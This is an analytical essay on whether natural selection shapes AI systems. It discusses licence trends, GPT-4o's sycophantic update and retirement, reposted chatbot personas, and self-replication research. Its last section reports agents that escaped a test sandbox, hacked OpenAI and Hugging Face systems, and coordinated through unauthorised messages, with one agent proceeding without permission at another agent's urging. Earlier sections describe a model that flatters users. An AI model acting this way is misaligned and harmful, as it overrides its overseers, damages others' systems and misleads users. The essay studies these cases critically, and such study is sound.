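Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. That may be right, but a trend between parents and offspring isn't evidence of selection, because it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Suppose 100 models have restrictive licences, 100 have permissive ones, and each has three offspring. If 15% of the restrictive models' offspring switch to permissive licences, the permissive share rises from 50% to 57.5% in one generation, although neither kind of model left more offspring.

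Researchers looking for selection would have to compare how many descendants models with different traits have. The result would depend on whether they counted offspring or downloads as copies. The model with the most offspring in the data, FLUX.1-dev, generates images, while the most downloaded model detects explicit images. Researchers would also have to control for quality. Google and Meta release popular models under their own licences, so a restrictive licence could be associated with many descendants even if developers disliked it.

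The site's rules and tools affect the trends too. Software that writes descriptions automatically could shorten the documentation even if no user preferred short descriptions. If the site required a full description of every model, the trend might reverse. The records don't cover whether a model flatters or deceives people, so they can't show whether selfish models are spreading.

### How GPT-4o gained and lost its place

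OpenAI's GPT-4o is better evidence about behaviour, because the company has described how it chose between versions. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and updated it several times. One update, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The updated model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released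 the update anyway. Three days later it began to restore the previous version.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and VentureBeat reports that they valued GPT-4o's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o movement called this a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

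| Stage | Who or what selected | Basis for the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the April 2025 update | OpenAI's training program | Several rewards, including users' ratings | More flattery |
| Decision to release | OpenAI | Good test results and approval from trial users | Release, despite some testers' doubts |
| First days of use | OpenAI | Feedback and internal checks | Return to the previous version |
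| August 2025 | OpenAI | Protests from users | GPT-4o restored for subscribers |
| Design of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Feedback from people who liked GPT-4o | Newer models with adjustable warmth |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Low use, and improvements in newer models | GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT |

Users' approval favoured flattery in April and attachment in August, but it affected the number of copies mainly through OpenAI, which could give users' ratings more weight or overrule them. This is domestication, with OpenAI as the breeder, and in one case the company measured the wrong thing and then corrected its mistake.

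The case also supports one of Hendrycks's worries. He expected people to grow attached to charming AIs and object to switching them off, and in August 2025 they did. Their attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. This could have happened without the model wanting or planning it. Its supporters weren't defending the April update, which had been gone for more than three months. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's general style as people-pleasing.

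A trait can outlast the model that made it popular, because later models can inherit it through the developer's decisions. OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company therefore worked against extreme flattery while keeping some of the warmth people had liked.

GPT-4o's retirement is weak evidence that OpenAI was selecting against attachment, because companies regularly replace old models, whatever their personalities. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT only a month later, on 11 March 2026, although it had designed that model partly to please GPT-4o's supporters.

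The figure of 0.1% is also a poor measure of how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because by then it was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. We don't know how much of its appeal came from flattery, since it also offered warmth, familiarity and help with creative work. A trial that changed only the flattery could separate these effects, but the April update changed several things at once.

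### Personas that spread through reposted text

Some of GPT-4o's supporters tried to keep its manner without OpenAI's help, as *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported shortly before the model's retirement. Other users had already been passing on chatbot *personas*, the characters that a model adopts in conversation.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a group of chatbot personas that emerged in the spring of 2025. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. From early April, many people announced that their chatbot had "awakened", and most of them had been using GPT-4o. The chatbots wrote at length about consciousness and something called "the Spiral", and their users posted the results.

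Some of the posts were "seeds", short prompts intended to produce a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Users also made "spores", longer records of a particular persona that could restore it later, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked, even on GPT-5.

Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic because they encouraged false beliefs in users, who then helped produce more such personas. A reader objected that a host doesn't usually volunteer. People who believe a chatbot is a mind in distress may just be trying to help it. Lopez replied that an ant infected with a parasitic fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite.

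Lopez's reply is fair if "parasite" describes effects and not feelings. But the reader also argued that nobody can forecast which texts will spread without knowing why people repost them, and that is harder to answer. Describing Christianity only as a text that gets copied would leave out the main reason Christians copy it, which is that they believe it.

It is also unclear what is being copied. Posting a seed doesn't copy GPT-4o's weights, though it may lead people to use the model more. Nor does it copy the persona directly, because another chatbot has to recreate it from the text. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) argues that what reproduces is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models. On this view, the persona is more like a symptom of an infection. A persona could be friendly, and even sincere, while the pattern behind it spreads in a way that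 harms people.

The text is the most practical unit for measuring descent, since researchers can compare dated posts and see what changed. A chain letter spreads in much the same way. It has no goals, and a person must decide to pass on each copy.

### Selection or repetition?

Thousands of similar personas could appear without any selection. The same model may give similar answers to many people who have similar interests and ask similar questions, even if none of them has seen another's posts. Some of Lopez's evidence fits this explanation. Users were upset to find ideas from their own conversations in other people's posts, which Lopez takes as a sign that the themes had mostly arisen independently. The phenomenon also cooled noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o.

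With selection, a seed's wording would affect how fast it spread. Suppose one seed asks readers to repost it and another doesn't. Each week, an average of 1.5 new copies replace each copy of the first, and an average of 0.8 replace each copy of the second. If both start with 100 copies, after five weeks there will be about 759 copies of the first and 33 of the second. If both had grown at the same rate, seeds would have become more common without selection between the two.

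A real study would also have to check whether the request to repost caused the difference, since the first seed might have come from someone with more followers. Researchers could compare different versions posted by the same people in the same forums, or find cases where someone removed the request and see whether the text then spread more slowly.

Douglas makes predictions that could count against the comparison with parasites. If selection is strong, personas should divide into distinct types according to how they spread. Those that depend on a long private relationship should do relatively little harm, because a user in crisis may stop using the chatbot. Those that spread through public posts could do more harm, because the user only has to keep going long enough to post, and a dramatic breakdown might attract attention.

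Douglas also expects features that help a persona spread, such as asking for continued existence, to remain common while decorative ones, such as spirals, change. If companies try to suppress the personas, he expects harder-to-detect versions to appear within months. He wrote that if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection.

Even if the predictions came true, selection might not be the reason. A new model could produce different personas because its developers had trained it differently, and users could deliberately disguise their posts after seeing others removed. Douglas acknowledges that people and models can plan in ways that biological parasites can't, that texts mix freely, and that companies may replace a model within months. To distinguish selection from planning, researchers would need to trace successive versions and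 check whether many failed before a few spread.

Lopez found cases by searching public posts, which turns up personas whose users post a lot and misses those that stayed in private conversations. The collection therefore can't show how common such personas were, or that most of them encouraged people to spread them. It also can't show what would have happened without the updates to GPT-4o that spring. Lopez suspects that the 27 March update was mainly responsible, but another update, which let ChatGPT remember past conversations, followed two weeks later.

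### Has any AI system reproduced outside human control?

People decide whether to repost a seed, whereas nobody would control the copying of a feral AI.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on skills that such reproduction would require, including obtaining computing power and copying weights. They found no credible threat at the time, but the models succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving quickly. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents copied themselves to another computer, and successful copies could repeat the process. The researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, and real networks are often better protected (Euronews, 2026).

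The most serious incident outside a planned test came in July 2026, when OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well they could break into computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents looking for a way to pass the test escaped from the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had removed the intruder and found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

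The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for each other and shared their discoveries. Some began calling themselves a "swarm" and working on goals other agents had suggested. One hesitated to act without permission, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others read the messages and refused to take part.

A reader of Boudry's essay argued that the incident had erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI, and described the agents' behaviour as "functional self-preservation and replication strategies". The companies' accounts don't support this description, because neither company reports that a model copied its weights to an outside computer or started new copies of itself there.

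Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, makes the same distinction, noting that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had since deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. A dog that gets out and kills a neighbour's chickens has done harm, but it isn't feral if its owner can bring it home and still decides whether it breeds.

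The conditions for natural selection were only partly present during the incident. The agents varied in what they did, and messages carried methods and goals from one agent to another, which is a form of inheritance. But OpenAI's tests determined how many agents ran, and there is no sign that joining the swarm led to more agents being started than refusing did. One could instead treat the messages as the population, since useful ones influenced more agents. Showing selection among them would require counting how often agents reused each message over repeated rounds, and the published accounts don't include those figures.

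Some of the behaviour also reappeared without being passed on. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board in early July, when it rebuilt the system they had used, and by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. The same training and difficult tests may have led them to the same solution, just as one model may give many users the same persona.

Selection in the minimal sense did take place earlier, during training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. OpenAI thinks these began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. A training program did the selecting, using rewards that people had chosen, and the harm came from what was rewarded, as it does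 when an egg farmer breeds from aggressive hens.

The test itself also encouraged persistence, which can be explained without a survival drive. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that the model had followed its assigned goal in an unexpected way rather than abandoning it.

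OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. This suggests that the setting was an important cause, but it doesn't show how a model trained with different rewards would have behaved in the original test. The incident also can't show what agents would have done if they had had more time and access to their own weights.

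By late 2026, no publicly documented AI system had kept reproducing outside human control. This is reassuring about the systems people have examined, but less so about any they have missed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. A population of copies that hid successfully would also go unrecognised, so it would be missing from the record. Investigators who found such a population would still have to compare the copies over several generations to learn whether selection was changing them, and in which direction.
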